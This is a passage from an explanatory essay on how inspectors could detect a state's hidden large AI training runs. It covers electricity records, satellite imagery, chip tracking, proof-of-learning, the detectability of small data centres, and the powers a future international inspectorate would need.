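Staff may remember events that the machines did not record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls interviews simple and well tried, but says their value is unclear because it depends on how well staff can lie. Inspectors would do best to ask different people about details that can be checked. An electrician can say when the power came on, which the utility's bills should confirm. A shift manager can say how often the cooling failed, and a purchasing clerk may know how many replacement chips the site ordered. Several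 people can agree to deny that any AI training took place, but they will find it harder to invent matching maintenance histories.

### In place of uranium particles

In 2003 the dust at Kalaye contradicted Iran's account because it survived the rebuilding of the site, outside laboratories could analyze it, and its isotopes revealed something about how the uranium had been made. Several traces of AI training have one or two of these qualities, but none has all three.

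| Trace | False statement it could contradict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity records | The site has hardly run | They do not show what the chips computed |
| Dated satellite images | The building is new, or is a warehouse | They show nothing indoors |
| Serial numbers and foreign sales records | The state has no such chips, or has only just bought them | Many older chips have no traceable owner |
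| Activity logs | The chips only served users | The operator can alter them unless someone secured them in advance |
| Saved models and training records | Nobody trained a model this large | The operator can delete them or move them elsewhere |
| A public model that matches no declared training run | The state has declared all its training | The state can keep the model secret |

Electricity records come closest to the dust in how hard they are to remove. A run of 10²⁶ operations on the H100 site uses about 97 gigawatt-hours, as much as some 9,000 American households use in a year. Bills for that much power would contradict a claim by the state that it switched the site on last week. A state could falsify its utility's bills, but the power reaching a substation has to match the power leaving it, apart from small losses, so one false bill would not match other records. Where two countries'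 grids connect, a neighbour may hold some of those records. However, the records would not show whether the site used the power for a training run or for serving chatbots.

The state also cannot alter satellite archives. According to its methodology, Epoch AI uses free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to date when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Such images would show roughly how long the building could have been in use.

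Inspectors can learn much more about the work itself from a saved model. Researchers commonly estimate the computation used in training as six operations times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of text fragments it learned from. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments of text would have taken about 10²⁶ operations. The file shows the number of parameters but not the amount of text, so inspectors would also need training records.

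Such records can be convincing. *OVIG* (2026) describes proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and records which data it used at each stage. A verifier can then repeat selected steps and check whether the results match. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes evidence that could also show a developer did not use particular data. Purely mathematical proofs would require less trust, but *OVIG* finds that they still take too much computation for routine training of large models.

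These methods are good at catching a developer that has kept records and lied about them, but they offer little against one that has kept none. Finding no files at the engineer's site would not clear the state, and a model found there might have been copied from somewhere else. An agreement could make missing records a breach in themselves. That would remove most of the benefit of deleting the evidence, though it would not reveal what the site had trained.

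The best parallel with the particles may be a publicly available model, which is evidence found outside the site. The enriched uranium at Natanz matched nothing that Iran had declared, so Iran had to explain where it came from. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes matching every publicly available model to a verified training run, so a capable new model without one would also require an explanation. The comparison works only if the state releases the model, and a government that had hidden a site might well keep the model for its own use.

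### How long the inspectors' advantages will last

In some ways this case is easier than Natanz. The site needs as much electricity as a small city, only a few companies could have made its chips, and there are few sites like it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, though this is probably too low. But software leaves no dust to sample, a model can be copied abroad without a shipment, and a data centre has many legitimate uses.

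Some of the physical advantages are shrinking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued, computing power that needed 70 MW on H100s would need less than 10 MW in just over four years, and satellites could no longer detect it reliably. Better training methods would reduce the requirement further.

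Researchers disagree about how well an inspectorate could cope with smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, because a data centre drawing 100 kW is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary businesses. Parshall is more hopeful, because even 16 H100s draw about 26 kW day and night, and in a sample of buildings averaging over 50 kW, only 0.8% had such steady demand. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States could follow up the suspicious cases with around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as its workplace safety agency already makes.

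The two views differ partly because Parshall assumes access to load data from the whole national grid. A government searching its own territory could get this data, but a foreign inspectorate investigating a state that is hiding something probably could not. The more pessimistic view is therefore safer for international purposes. As sites shrink, the inspectorate will depend more on people like the engineer to tell it where to look.

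States still have time to prepare for verification at large sites. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, including the time needed to build and install special monitoring hardware. A few years is far too long to wait after a tip arrives.

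### Powers to secure before the first tip

An inspectorate that had to negotiate each step with the accused state would repeat the delays of 2002. It would need at least the following powers from the start:

- to keep a register of large data centres and AI chips, including chips sold before the agreement;
- to receive reports from informants, satellite images, and sales records from companies and other governments, without telling the accused state;
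- to obtain electricity records from utilities, and to require large sites to keep logs and training records for a fixed period;
- to enter any suspect site, declared or not, within days;
- to count and identify chips, install its own meters, and re-run work on computers it controls;
- to interview staff in private;
- to demand a temporary shutdown if the state refuses access or the evidence points to an urgent danger.

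As of December 2026, no international body can use these powers against a state suspected of hidden AI work, because no agreement has created such a body. The draft by Scher and colleagues would provide for challenge inspections, protected informants and a technical body to run checks, but no government has adopted it. The IAEA has some comparable rights over nuclear material but none over AI chips. The EU's AI Office and the US Commerce Department can act on reports about AI companies and chip exports, but neither could send inspectors into another government's secret data centre.
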